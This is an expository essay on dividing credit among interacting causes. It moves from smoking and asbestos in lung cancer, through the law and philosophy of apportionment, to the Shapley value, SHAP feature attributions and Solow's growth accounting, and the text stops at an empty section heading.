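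The attributable fractions for a disease can correctly add up to any amount over 100%, because a single case can have several necessary causes. In 1976 the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described each case of a disease as the product of a sufficient cause, a set of "component causes" that together make the disease inevitable. If one man's cancer required cigarettes, asbestos and an inherited susceptibility, then removing any of the three would have prevented it, so his case counts in full towards three attributable fractions. The brain damage in phenylketonuria requires both the inherited disorder and an ordinary diet, so it is 100% attributable to each.

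If neither exposure ever prevents a cancer, the arithmetic used earlier for the two drugs shows that at least 431.9 of the 601.6 deaths (601.6 − 58.4 − 122.6 + 11.3), or 72%, would not have occurred without both exposures. These deaths are counted twice, once for smoking and once for asbestos, so an insurer that billed tobacco companies for 90% of the deaths and asbestos companies for 80% would collect 1.7 times what the deaths cost.

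Each fraction also depends on which groups are compared. The 90% compares smokers with men who never smoked, but a worker who already smokes can only choose whether to quit. Markowitz and colleagues published a study of a later group of insulators in 2013. According to The ASCO Post, lung cancer deaths were 177 per 10,000 among current smokers and about half that, 90 per 10,000, among those who had quit within the previous ten years. Only men who had quit more than 30 years earlier had rates similar to those of insulators who had never smoked.

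### Adding or multiplying

Klebe, Leigh and colleagues (2019), in *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, set the risk for men with neither exposure to 1 and divide the risk of about 53 for men with both into four parts. The background risk is 1, smoking adds 10, asbestos adds 4, and the remaining 38 depends on the interaction. On the additive scale, the interaction is much larger than the two separate effects combined.

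The interaction almost disappears on the log scale. Smoking alone multiplies the death rate by 10.85 and asbestos alone multiplies it by 5.17, so together they would multiply it by 56 if they didn't interact on this scale. They actually multiplied it by 53. The choice of scale therefore greatly affects a sequential split. On the additive scale, smoking gets 19% of the increase if it comes first and 92% if it comes second. On the log scale, it gets 60% if it comes first and 59% if it comes second.

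Biologists have reason to expect risks to multiply, because cancer develops in several steps. If one agent makes an early step four times as frequent and another makes a later step three times as frequent, together they produce twelve times as many cancers. It is less safe to infer from multiplying risks that two agents act on different steps, because smoke and asbestos also affect each other's dose. Klebe and colleagues describe evidence that asbestos fibres carry carcinogens from smoke into lung cells and that smoke makes it harder for the lungs to clear the fibres. One study found that the concentration of chrysotile, the most common type of asbestos, was about 50 times as high in smokers' airway tissue as in nonsmokers'. Even if multiplication describes the biology perfectly, someone deciding whom to protect first should count deaths, which means comparing risks on the additive scale.

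The close match in the 1979 data was also partly luck. Muscat et al. (1995) list only four never-smokers among the 276 insulation workers who died of lung cancer. With so few deaths, the asbestos-only rate of 58.4 has a 95% interval of very roughly 16 to 150 from chance alone. Multiplying would then predict anywhere from about 170 to 1,600 deaths for men with both exposures.

Markowitz and colleagues compared 2,377 insulators, 339 of whom died of lung cancer, with 54,243 blue-collar workers who had no asbestos exposure. They also separated men with asbestosis, the lung scarring that asbestos causes, from men whose chest X-rays showed none. The table, drawn from Klebe and colleagues and The ASCO Post, gives death rates relative to nonsmokers without asbestos exposure. The last two columns show what the combined figure would be if the risks added or multiplied.

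| Insulators | Asbestos alone | Smoking alone | Both | If added | If multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without asbestosis | 3.6 | 10.3 | 14.4 | 12.9 | 37.1 |
| With asbestosis | 7.4 | 10.3 | 36.8 | 16.7 | 76.2 |
| All | 5.2 | 10.3 | 28 | 14.5 | 53.6 |

For the men without asbestosis, the risks were nearly additive. Among those who smoked, removing smoking would have prevented 75% of the deaths and removing asbestos 28%, a total just over 100%. For the men with asbestosis, the fractions were 80% and 72%, so the overlap was large again. Klebe and colleagues regard asbestosis mainly as a marker of heavy exposure. If they are right, the size of the interaction may depend on the dose. But I wouldn't rule out a multiplicative interaction even in the first row.

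The figure of 3.6 has a 95% interval of 1.7 to 7.6. Multiplying the lower end of that interval by 10.3 gives 17.5, which is within the interval of 10.7 to 19.4 for men with both exposures.

Other studies mostly find that the combined risk is more than the sum. Klebe and colleagues cite a review by Lee that found this in 30 of 31 datasets, with no overall departure from multiplication. A pooled analysis of 14 studies in Europe and Canada, with 17,705 lung cancer patients, also found no departure from multiplication among men. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (2015) combined 17 studies and found much smaller effects of asbestos. The odds of lung cancer were 1.7 times the baseline with asbestos alone, 5.65 times with smoking alone and 8.7 times with both. Adding the two effects would give 6.35, and multiplying them would give 9.6. These figures give attributable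 fractions of about 80% for smoking and 35% for asbestos. They total about 115%, so the 170% for the 1979 insulation workers does not apply generally.

In this literature, a multiplicative interaction is a departure from multiplying, so its absence is what one would expect if the risks do multiply. The title *Absence of multiplicative interactions between occupational lung carcinogens and tobacco smoking* (2017) is therefore easy to misread as evidence against multiplication. British asbestos workers fit the multiplicative pattern, with an interaction on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative one. Among Quebec miners and millers, the review reports no interaction on either scale. That can't be exactly true if both exposures raise the risk, since risks that add don't also multiply. More likely, the study could not distinguish between the two patterns.

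### One worker's cancer in court

Suppose an insulation worker who smoked develops lung cancer and sues the company that made the asbestos. Klebe and colleagues report that one can't clearly tell from the tumour's position, cell type or genetic profile whether asbestos helped cause the cancer.

Courts have therefore turned to rates. If an exposure multiplies the risk by RR, the attributable fraction among exposed people is (RR − 1)/RR, which passes 50% when the risk more than doubles. Many lawyers treat a fraction above 50% as proof that the exposure more likely than not caused the disease. With the 1979 rates, asbestos multiplies a smoker's risk by 4.9 and smoking multiplies an asbestos worker's risk by 10.3, so both exposures pass easily. A court can use this test to conclude that each exposure was probably necessary, but not to divide the damages between them.

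The epidemiologist Sander Greenland objects to the test even for a single exposure, because an attributable fraction is not the probability that the exposure caused one person's disease. Suppose ten workers would all have developed cancer at 70, but an exposure causes them to develop it at 60. A count of lifetime cases would show no effect, although the exposure harmed all ten. An exposure can therefore be a probable cause at doses well below the one that doubles the risk.

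Some courts accept much smaller increases. Klebe and colleagues mention civil cases over occupational lung cancer in which a relative risk of 1.1, an attributable fraction of 9%, was enough to establish a material contribution. Luo and colleagues discuss *Sienkiewicz v Greif*, a 2011 UK Supreme Court case about mesothelioma, a cancer with almost no cause other than asbestos. The two sources of exposure were the general environment and work, and the workplace exposure raised the risk by only about 18%. The court still held the employer fully responsible, because the exposure had "materially increased the risk".

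American courts more often divide the damages. By the mid-1980s, 44 states had some form of comparative negligence, under which a careless plaintiff receives reduced damages instead of none (Strassfeld 1992, *Causal Comparisons*). Courts usually compare how careless each side was. This is awkward under strict liability, where a manufacturer must pay for harm from a dangerous product even if it took every care, so there may be no carelessness to compare with the plaintiff's. In a 1978 case against General Motors, a California judge likened the jury's task to comparing a quart of milk with a three-foot metal bar.

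At least 16 states responded by telling juries to compare causes, either alone or together with fault. Many legal scholars call this nonsense because, if the harm required both causes, neither was more necessary than the other. Strassfeld thinks the problem is instead that the phrase "more important cause" has too many conflicting meanings. He recommends asking how different the outcome would have been without each cause, and combining the answer with a judgement of each party's responsibility. He expects this to give only rough comparisons and doubts that any precise method of apportionment is possible.

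### Gravity, electricity and Jane's height

Some causes can be compared precisely. *Apportioning causal responsibility* (Sober 1994, reprinted from 1988) starts with a particle that gravity and an electrical force both accelerate. Newton's law of gravity and Coulomb's law give the two forces, and F = ma converts each into an acceleration. If gravity alone would accelerate the particle at 3 m/s² and the electrical force alone at 2 m/s² in the same direction, the particle accelerates at 5 m/s², of which gravity contributes 3 m/s².

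Sober distinguishes what gravity contributed from what difference it made. A physicist can calculate the gravitational component directly or compare the particle's motion with how it would have moved without gravity, and gets 3 either way because the forces add.

Jane's height has no such components. No law gives the centimetres her genes produce by themselves, and no second law gives the centimetres to add for her food. We can ask what difference her genes made only if we name another genotype she might have had and the conditions in which she would have grown up. If the norms of reaction were parallel, the answer would be the same in every environment, but it would still be the difference between two genotypes, not the part of Jane's height that came from her genes. There is also no common unit, as there is for forces, for deciding whether a change of genotype is larger or smaller than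 a change of diet.

Sober also appeals to locality, the idea that what a cause contributed to one individual's outcome should depend only on facts about that individual. (Lewontin uses "local" differently, to complain that the analysis of variance applies to only one population.) The particle's gravitational component is local in Sober's sense, since it stays the same whatever other particles are doing. Heritability is not. It shifts when Jane's neighbours improve their diets, so it can't measure what happened inside Jane.

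The insulation worker's case falls somewhere between the particle's and Jane's. Unlike genes, smoking and asbestos each have a natural zero, so the alternative to each is clear. Other men's death rates are only evidence about what would have happened to him, and better evidence about his own lungs could in principle replace them. But the effects of the two exposures don't add. If his cancer needed both, someone who knew everything about his body would know that it did, but still couldn't assign a percentage to each.

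### Does causation come in degrees?

Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, thinks there is a percentage to find. On his view, causation does not come in degrees, but events that jointly cause an effect can contribute to it to different extents. Baron and colleagues explain the idea with an example in which Alice, Bob and other people together surround a tree. Alice can't surround the tree more than Bob does, because neither surrounds it alone, but she can contribute more to surrounding it.

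Kaiserman sees tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, as a way of correcting injustices between one person and another, rather than punishing wrongdoers or spreading losses. He therefore argues that a defendant should pay only in proportion to how much the wrongdoing contributed to the harm. If the asbestos company contributed 40%, it would owe 40% of the worker's losses.

Baron and colleagues reply that courts can divide liability without degrees of causation. In their example, everyone releases ten litres of toxic liquid, but all of one person's liquid reaches a lake, while only a drop of another's does. The difference in how much pollution each caused is enough to explain why the first person is more to blame.

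That works for a lake because pollution comes in amounts. The worker has one cancer, which can't be divided into a part caused by smoking and a part caused by asbestos. A court could instead compare how much each exposure raised his risk, but the result again depends on which exposure is counted first. In the 1979 rates, smoking alone adds 111.3 and asbestos alone adds 47.1, a split of 70 to 30. For someone exposed to both, removing smoking lowers the rate by 543.2 and removing asbestos lowers it by 479, a split of 53 to 47. On a million-dollar claim, the choice between these measures would shift about $170,000. Neither is Kaiserman's own formula, but they show how much the split depends on whether contribution is measured by sufficiency or necessity.

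Baron and colleagues find it plausible that, across a whole population, smoking is a stronger cause of a disease than some other factor. They therefore need not object to ranking smoking and asbestos as causes of lung cancer among insulation workers.

### Averaging over what might have happened

Luo and colleagues worked out how to calculate the percentages a court needs. They use Norwegian data in which the risk of lung cancer was 0.12% with neither exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. They classify people by latent causal type, meaning whether a person would develop cancer under each of the four combinations of exposures. Nobody can observe a worker's type, because he lives through only one combination.

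Their method needs two factual assumptions. The first is no confounding, which means that among people with the same measured background factors, every exposure group has the same mix of types. The second is monotonicity, which means that neither exposure ever prevents a cancer. The observed risks are consistent with monotonicity, but averages can't prove that it holds for every person. Under monotonicity, a worker who had both exposures and developed cancer could be any of five types.

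| Type | Gets cancer | Probability | Equal rule: smoking, asbestos | Workplace rule: smoking, asbestos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergistic | only with both exposures | 67–79% | 50%, 50% | 40%, 60% |
| Smoking-only | whenever he smokes | 6–18% | 100%, 0% | 80%, 20% |
| Asbestos-only | whenever he has asbestos exposure | 0–12% | 0%, 100% | 0%, 100% |
| Parallel | with either exposure | 0–12% | 50%, 50% | 30%, 70% |
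| Doomed | in any case | 3% | 0%, 0% | 0%, 10% |

The last two columns show how each apportionment rule would divide responsibility if the type were known. Any remainder goes to background factors such as the worker's own susceptibility. The equal rule gives full responsibility to a sole active cause and splits it evenly between two. It also handles the parallel type, where either exposure alone would have been enough, so neither passes the but-for test. A cause's average responsibility is the sum of its shares across the types, each weighted by that type's probability.

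The probabilities are ranges because the four risks don't reveal how many people are of the parallel type. Under the equal rule this makes no difference. If one more person is parallel, the same four risks require one more synergistic person, one fewer smoking-only and one fewer asbestos-only. Smoking gains two halves and loses one whole, and so does asbestos. The unknown number cancels, leaving

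smoking's responsibility = (r₁₁ + r₁₀ − r₀₁ − r₀₀) / 2r₁₁,

where r₁₁ is the risk with both exposures, r₁₀ with smoking alone, r₀₁ with asbestos alone and r₀₀ with neither. Smoking gets 51.8%, asbestos 45.6% and background factors 2.7%. The formula averages smoking's added risk over the two orders of a sequential split, which makes it a Shapley value.

Luo and colleagues show that the cancellation happens under any balanced rule, meaning one where a cause's shares for the synergistic and parallel types add up to the same total as its shares for the smoking-only and asbestos-only types. The workplace rule, meant for cases where negligent asbestos exposure seems more blameworthy than smoking, is not balanced, because smoking's shares add up to 70% for the first pair and 80% for the second. Under this rule, the data can only narrow asbestos's share to between 56.2% and 57.4% and smoking's to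 between 40.2% and 41.4%. A mirror-image rule that favours blaming smoking puts smoking's share between 61.2% and 62.4%. Another rule, which is balanced but assigns more to the worker's own vulnerability, gives smoking 32.6%, asbestos 30.1% and background factors 37.4%.

The uncertainty about types therefore changes the answer by about one percentage point, while the choice of rule moves smoking's share from 33% to 62% and changes which exposure gets the larger share. The bounds also assume the four risks are known exactly, so they leave out sampling error and any confounding. Luo and colleagues leave the choice of rule to lawyers and other experts.

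Klebe and colleagues argue that when a worker has had both exposures, both must have acted to some extent in producing the cancer. Asbestos may well have taken part in a smoking-only worker's cancer, but he would have developed cancer without it. The equal rule then assigns asbestos nothing, because it counts only whether the exposure made a difference. A court that cares about participation would want a different rule, possibly the workplace rule, which assigns asbestos 20% in such cases.

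The choice of rule sometimes matters less. Luo and colleagues repeat the calculation with an invented risk of 4% for asbestos alone, keeping the other three risks the same. All four rules then give asbestos a larger share than smoking, and even the one designed to favour blaming smoking gives asbestos about 65%.

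## The Shapley value: a division rule that always gives an answer

The equal rule that Luo and colleagues applied to smoking and asbestos is the simplest case of a method for dividing a result among any number of contributors. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published the method in 1953 to solve a problem in game theory. The field's founders, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had assumed that players can put a value on every prospect a game might lead to, including having to play another game. But nobody had a general way to value a game in which players gain by joining forces. *A value for n-person games* (2009), a reprint of Shapley's paper, derives a value for games in which players cooperate and can pay one another in something like money. The only input is v(S), the amount that each possible group S of players could win.

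### Averaging over every order

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, lines the players up at random, with every order equally likely, and credits each player with whatever they add to the group already in line. A player's value is the average of these amounts over all the orders. As a formula, the value for player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

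where n is the number of players and the sum covers every group S that leaves out i. The second bracket is what i adds to S. The first is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Those members can arrive in |S|! different orders, the players after i in (n − |S| − 1)! orders, and all n players in n! orders.

One of Shapley's examples is a market in gloves, where a pair sells for a dollar and an odd glove is worthless. Suppose Ann has a right glove, while Bob and Carl each have a left one. Ann adds a dollar in four of the six possible orders, all those in which she doesn't come first, so her value is two thirds of a dollar. Bob adds a dollar only in the order Ann, Bob, Carl, so his value is a sixth of a dollar. Carl's value is the same by symmetry.

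To apply the formula to causes, let v(S) be the change from the baseline when only the causes in S are present. With two causes, each one's Shapley value is the average of what it adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. For the field in the first section, fertiliser gets 30 of the 70 extra sacks and irrigation gets 40. The results for the 1979 lung cancer rates are below, with the log scale in natural logarithms.

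| | Added first | Added second | Average | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking, additive scale | 111.3 | 543.2 | 327.3 | 55% |
| Asbestos, additive scale | 47.1 | 479.0 | 263.1 | 45% |
| Smoking, log scale | 2.38 | 2.33 | 2.36 | 59% |
| Asbestos, log scale | 1.64 | 1.59 | 1.62 | 41% |

The arithmetic is exact, but smoking's share still changes with the scale, because the scale is part of v, which someone has to choose before using the formula. The share is also more informative on the log scale, where the order hardly matters, so 59% is a fair summary. On the additive scale, 55% is far from both sequential splits, which gave smoking 19% and 92%.

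### Why the axioms leave only one rule

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of axioms. He used three, but later accounts such as *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) usually list four. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the whole gain. Symmetry requires equal shares for two players who add the same amount to every group that contains neither of them. The null player axiom gives nothing to a player who adds nothing to any group. Additivity requires that when two games are combined, each player's share is the sum of their shares in the two games. For example, the number of lung cancer deaths credited to smoking must equal the number of deaths before 65 credited to it plus the number of later deaths credited to it.

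The lung cancer rates show how these axioms determine the answer. The increase of 590.3 deaths is the sum of three simpler games. The first is worth 111.3 whenever smoking is present, the second is worth 47.1 whenever asbestos is present, and the third is worth 431.9 only when both are present. Asbestos is a null player in the first game and smoking is a null player in the second, so smoking gets all 111.3 and asbestos gets all 47.1. The two are interchangeable in the third game, so each gets half of the 431.9. Smoking's shares add up to 327.3, as before. A game with any number of players can be split up in this way, so the Shapley value always divides an interaction equally among the causes it requires.

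Some rival rules drop the efficiency requirement. The Banzhaf value, one of several measures compared in *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), gives equal weight to every group a player could join. When a task requires three people, each gets a quarter of the credit, leaving a quarter unassigned.

The null player axiom gives a zero share to a cause that never changes the outcome, but a cause with a zero share may also have changed it. If fertiliser added 10 sacks on dry land and destroyed 10 on irrigated land, its Shapley value would be zero, although it changed the yield of every field. *Null importance* (2026) warns against reading a zero share as no contribution.

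Critics question the additivity axiom most. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes a game theory textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient" and less innocent than the other axioms. Without additivity, a rule could give null players nothing and split the total equally among the other players, so smoking and asbestos would get 50% each. Another rule could divide the deaths in proportion to the number each cause would produce alone, which would give smoking 70%.

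H. Peyton Young gave a good reply to this criticism in 1985. He proved that additivity and the null player axiom can both be replaced with the requirement that a player's share never falls if their marginal effects stay the same or rise. The equal split fails that test. If asbestos became less deadly by the same amount for smokers and nonsmokers, the equal split would assign fewer deaths to smoking, even though smoking's own effects hadn't changed.

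The symmetry axiom rules out the sequential split. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, consider the product of three variables that all equal 1, where the product is almost always 0 otherwise. The Shapley value credits each variable with a third. Introducing the variables in a fixed order gives all the credit to the last one, and this satisfies the other three axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi use the example to correct an earlier claim that symmetry was redundant.

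### One cause redescribed as two

Instant coffee needs powder and hot water, so under the Shapley value each gets half the credit for the cup. If someone lists water and heat as separate causes, each of the three causes gets a third, and the powder's share falls from a half to a third although nothing about the coffee has changed. The same happens with any outcome that needs every one of its causes.

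For lung cancer, redescribing one cause can change which exposure gets the larger share. Suppose a mask would have stopped every asbestos fibre, so that the asbestos exposure had two causes, the firm's use of asbestos and the worker's lack of a mask. The death rates don't change, but the Shapley value now splits the interaction of 431.9 three ways. Smoking gets 111.3 + 144.0 = 255.3, or 43%, and the two causes of the asbestos exposure together get 57%. If smoking were redescribed as two necessary causes instead, its combined share would be 68%. On the log scale, splitting either exposure moves smoking's share by less than half a percentage point, because the interaction is so small.

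Counting one player as two can also reduce that player's share. Suppose a committee has one member with two votes and two members with one vote each, and a motion needs three votes. The member with two votes casts the deciding vote in two thirds of the possible voting orders. If two people held those votes separately, all four members would have equal power, so the pair would have only half the total. *False name manipulations in weighted voting games* (2009) studies how much voters can gain or lose by splitting their votes like this.

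The problem shrinks when every participant is small. Shapley found that on a farm with many owners who each bring a little land and labour, dividing them into even smaller owners barely changes the values. An analyst can imitate this by cutting each cause into many small doses and introducing them evenly. Sundararajan and Najmi compare the two approaches using the outcome (x₁ + x₂)³, with x₁ rising from 0 to 5 and x₂ from 0 to 1. The ordinary Shapley value splits the total of 216 into 170 and 46. The small-dose method gives 180 and 36, the same 5-to-1 ratio as the changes themselves. But it requires the outcome at intermediate doses, which a four-cell table doesn't contain.

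A more common repair is the Owen value, which Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. As Naudot and colleagues explain, it applies Shapley's rule first between groups of players and then within each group. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) lists five axioms that only the Owen value satisfies. If the firm's asbestos and the missing mask form one group, smoking's share returns to 55% and the other two get 22% each.

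The Owen value assumes that the groups are known. A lawyer for the asbestos firm might prefer to group smoking with going without a mask, because both were the worker's choices. That group would get 59% and the firm 41%, and smoking's share would fall to 37%. Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different groupings are not comparable.

### Explaining variance and predictions

Statisticians also use the Shapley value to divide what a regression explains. The players are the predictors, and v(S) is R², the fraction of the outcome's variance that a regression explains using only the predictors in S. Kumar and colleagues trace this use to William Kruskal in 1987.

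In an invented example, parents' income affects their children's wages only by paying for more schooling. Schooling alone explains 30% of the variance in wages, parents' income alone explains 12%, and the two together still explain 30%. The Shapley value gives schooling 24 points and parents' income 6. The 12-point overlap only reflects the correlation between schooling and parents' income, and is not evidence that one changes the effect of the other.

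*A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) objects that Shapley values can give importance to irrelevant variables, which makes them unreliable for choosing predictors. Parents' income, for example, gets 6 points but adds nothing to a regression that already includes schooling. It is still a cause of wages, so someone studying inequality might think 6 points is too few.

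Machine learning researchers apply the same rule to single predictions. In SHAP, a popular method Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, the players are the features of one case, such as an applicant's age and income. The quantity to divide is the difference between the model's prediction for that case and its average prediction. Calculating the shares exactly requires v for every combination of features, or 1,024 values for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case.

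The choice of scale matters here too. A logit model's output can be log-odds, a probability or a yes-or-no decision, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) asks whether the explanations of all three agree. They can differ. Suppose the log-odds start at −2, feature A adds 3 and feature B adds 1. A gets 75% of the credit for the change in log-odds and 80% for the change in probability. If the decision is yes whenever the probability is above 50%, A gets all the credit for the decision, because A alone raises the probability above 50% and B alone doesn't.

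### What it means for a feature to be absent

A farmer can leave out the fertiliser, but an analyst can't run a loan model that uses income without giving it some input for income. To calculate v(S), the analyst must therefore decide what to give the model in place of the features outside S.

Suppose half the people in a town have high incomes and live in the north, and the other half have low incomes and live in the south. A bank's model uses only postcode, and approves everyone in the north and no one in the south. For an approved applicant, the prediction is 100% and the average prediction is 50%, which leaves 50 percentage points to divide between income and postcode. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, analyse an abstract version of this case, with two features that are always equal and a model that uses only one.

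Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition averages the prediction over people who share the known features. Income and postcode can each be inferred from the other, so each gets 25 points, although the model doesn't use income. The marginal definition keeps the known feature and draws the other from the whole town, whether or not the two fit together. Postcode then gets all 50 points. Lundberg and Lee used the marginal definition as an approximation because the conditional one is hard to compute, but Janzing and colleagues argue that the marginal one is correct. A model's inputs cause its output, and changing an input that the model doesn't use has no effect.

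Sundararajan and Najmi found the same problem in real data on 442 diabetes patients. Their model ignored seven of its ten features, yet the conditional method credited all seven. The method also fails when data is so sparse that every feature value is unique to one patient. Any single feature then identifies the patient, so all ten get equal credit whatever the model does. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was enough to cause this. Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace missing features with values from a fixed baseline case, which gives ignored features zero credit. The result then depends on which baseline is chosen. If it is a low-income applicant from the south, the approved applicant has 100 points to explain instead of 50.

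Kumar and colleagues think both the conditional and the marginal definitions have serious problems. The marginal one requires predictions for rich southerners, who don't exist in this town, so the result depends on the model's predictions for cases unlike any in its training data. In 2020 Slack and colleagues exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but not in the artificial cases SHAP used to test them. The conditional definition avoids such cases, and some researchers like that it credits features the model doesn't use, because that can reveal that a model is using postcode as a stand-in for race. But, as in the splitting problem, its shares change if an analyst adds a duplicate feature.

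### Using causal order

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) drops the symmetry axiom so that the division can take account of what causes what. Credit is a weighted average of sequential splits, with weights chosen by the analyst. Using only orders that put causes before their effects favours root causes, and using only the reverse orders favours immediate ones. In the wage example, parents' income gets 12 of the 30 points if it comes first and none if schooling does, compared with 6 under the ordinary Shapley value.

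Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value, but it had the largest value of any feature once age, sex, race and native country came before features they might influence, such as marital status and occupation.

In 2020, Heskes and colleagues proposed a causal Shapley value that instead changes what it means for a feature to be absent. In their version, v(S) is the average prediction if someone set the features in S to their actual values and let any effects on the other features follow. According to *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026), this version keeps all four axioms.

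Suppose income determines where people in the town live, and a second model approves the same people using only their income. The table shows how many of the 50 points each method gives to income and to postcode.

| Method | Postcode model: income, postcode | Income model: income, postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | 25, 25 | 25, 25 |
| Marginal | 0, 50 | 50, 0 |
| Causal | 25, 25 | 50, 0 |
| Asymmetric, causes first | 50, 0 | 50, 0 |

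The marginal method shows which feature each model uses. The causal method also counts how one feature affects another in the town. Raising someone's income moves them north, which gets them approved by the postcode model, but moving them north doesn't raise their income. The asymmetric method gives all the credit to income, the root cause, whichever model the bank uses. An auditor checking the bank's software needs the marginal row, while an applicant deciding what to change needs the causal one.

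The causal method requires a model of how the features affect one another, while the asymmetric method requires only their causal order, or part of it. Kumar and colleagues consider it a significant limitation that the shares depend so heavily on how much the analyst knows. Neither method helps with smoking and asbestos, because neither exposure causes the other. Every order remains possible, so the shares stay at 55% and 45%.

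Readers also need causal knowledge to interpret a share. In an example from *cc-Shapley* (2026), a measurement depends on whether a patient has diabetes and on a second factor. A model that predicts diabetes can use the second factor to correct the measurement, so high values of that factor get negative Shapley values. A reader might conclude that the factor protects against diabetes, when it only affects the measurement.

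### Sharing a bill and measuring a cause

The Shapley value is easiest to defend as a way to share costs. In 1973 Littlechild and Owen considered how to charge aircraft of different sizes for a runway. Suppose three airlines share a runway, and building one just for each airline's aircraft would cost 30, 50 and 90 million dollars. All three split the first 30 million equally, the two with larger aircraft split the next 20 million, and the one with the largest pays the last 40 million. They pay 10, 20 and 60 million in total, which are their Shapley values. The list of airlines is not in dispute, engineers can estimate what each runway would cost, and airlines with the same needs pay the same. Airlines that accept the axioms as fair have a good reason to accept the bills.

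Even when the thing being divided is money, there are other ways to divide it. Shapley describes a landlord who owns a field and peasants who work it. Suppose the crop is worth 60 with one peasant and 80 with two. The Shapley value gives the landlord about 47 and each peasant about 17. Under pure competition, each peasant would earn what the last one hired adds, which is 20, leaving the landlord 40. Shapley presents the Shapley value division as a "fair division" and doesn't claim that markets would produce it.

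The rule is harder to defend as a measure of causation. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, about beetles that grow long wings if they live at a certain temperature and have at least one of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, the Shapley value gives the temperature two thirds of the credit and each mutation a sixth, the same split as for Ann, Bob and Carl. Bob's sixth makes sense as bargaining power because, as Shapley points out, traders with surplus gloves could agree to hold some back, rather than let competition make left gloves worthless. That defense doesn't work for mutations, which can't make agreements. Lipton thinks the temperature is the better explanation because it was necessary, whereas the beetle needed only one of the two mutations.

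*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) defends the causal reading for sequences of actions. It defines v by comparing what happened with what would have happened under different actions, and proves that the resulting Shapley values meet four criteria for causal credit, including that an action with no causal effect gets no credit. This answers the objection that Shapley values ignore causation, provided that v itself comes from causal comparisons. But the proof takes the list of actions as given, so we can't use it to decide whether the missing mask belongs on the list.

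*CAS* (2026) makes a more modest claim. It requires the analyst to declare a baseline and a target level for every action, defines v as the expected outcome when some of the actions move to their targets, and calls Shapley's formula "an allocation mechanism". That description also seems right for the lung cancer rates. Smoking's 327.3 is an average of two real differences, and removing smoking would not lower the death rate by that amount in either group of smokers.

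## Growth accounting: capital, labour and the residual

Output per person in America rose from about $765 a year on the eve of the Revolution to $26,847 in 1997, measured at 1992 prices. *Total Factor Productivity* (Hulten, 2001) begins with these figures and the dispute over what explains the rise. Some economists give most of the credit to better technology, others to the accumulation of capital, such as machines and buildings. They usually divide the credit by growth accounting, which weights each input by what the market pays for it, whereas the Shapley value averages over the orders in which causes could arrive.

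### From a production function to a residual

Robert Solow gave the method its theoretical basis in 1957. He assumed that a country's output depends on its inputs through a production function,

Q = A × F(K, L),

where Q is output, K is the stock of capital and L is the amount of labour. A measures how much output the country gets from given amounts of both, so a 1% rise in A alone raises output by 1%. Over a short period, the growth rates are related by

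growth of Q = e_K × growth of K + e_L × growth of L + growth of A.

The weights e_K and e_L are elasticities. Each is the percentage by which output rises when that input alone rises by 1%.

Nobody can observe the elasticities directly, so Solow used incomes instead. The elasticity for capital is its marginal product (the extra output from one more unit of capital) multiplied by K/Q. If the rent on a machine equals the value of its marginal product, this is the total rent on all capital divided by the total value of output, which is capital's share of national income. The same reasoning applies to labour. Writing s_K and s_L for the two income shares gives

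residual = growth of Q − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L.

The residual is the growth of total factor productivity, which is Solow's A. In the US private business sector from 1948 to 1996, output grew by 3.4% a year, capital by 3.7% and labour by 1.4%. If capital received 35% of income, it contributed 1.3 percentage points and labour 0.9, which leaves a residual of 1.2.

Solow studied US output per hour of work from 1909 to 1949 and credited about seven eighths of its growth to technical change. That fraction comes from a sequential split, which changes capital first and technology second. Output per hour rose from $0.623 to $1.275, and Solow estimated that A, his index of technology, rose by a factor of 1.809. Dividing $1.275 by 1.809 gives $0.705, which is what an hour of work would have produced with 1949 capital and 1909 technology. The split therefore credits 8 cents of the 65-cent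 increase to capital and 57 cents to technical change.

This split adds capital first. If technology were added first, it would get 50 cents, or 77%, and capital would get 15 cents. Because technology (A) multiplies output, the two causes don't interact on the log scale, and technology gets 83% in either order. All three figures support Solow's conclusion that technical change mattered far more than capital.

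### What the formula assumes

Solow's method assumes that competition sets the pay of capital and labour. Iwata, Khan and Murao (2003) note that this assumption lets economists replace elasticities with income shares. Robert Hall showed in 1988 that the residual is a biased estimate of the growth of A when firms have enough market power to charge more than their marginal cost. Solow's method cannot correct this bias because it uses prices in place of marginal products.

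Economists also usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Wages and payments to capital then add up to the value of output, so an economist can calculate capital's income by subtracting wages from that value. According to Hulten, only this step requires constant returns. An economist with separate data on capital's income does not need the assumption.

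The formula also assumes that technical change is neutral, meaning that it raises the marginal products of capital and labour in the same proportion. But technology might instead make each hour of labour equivalent to more hours, as if the workforce had grown. (Effective compute, a measure of AI progress, similarly treats better algorithms as extra computing power.) In that case, the residual is labour's income share multiplied by the rate at which technology improves labour. So the residual can rise because labour's share rises, even if that rate hasn't changed.

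### What ends up in the residual

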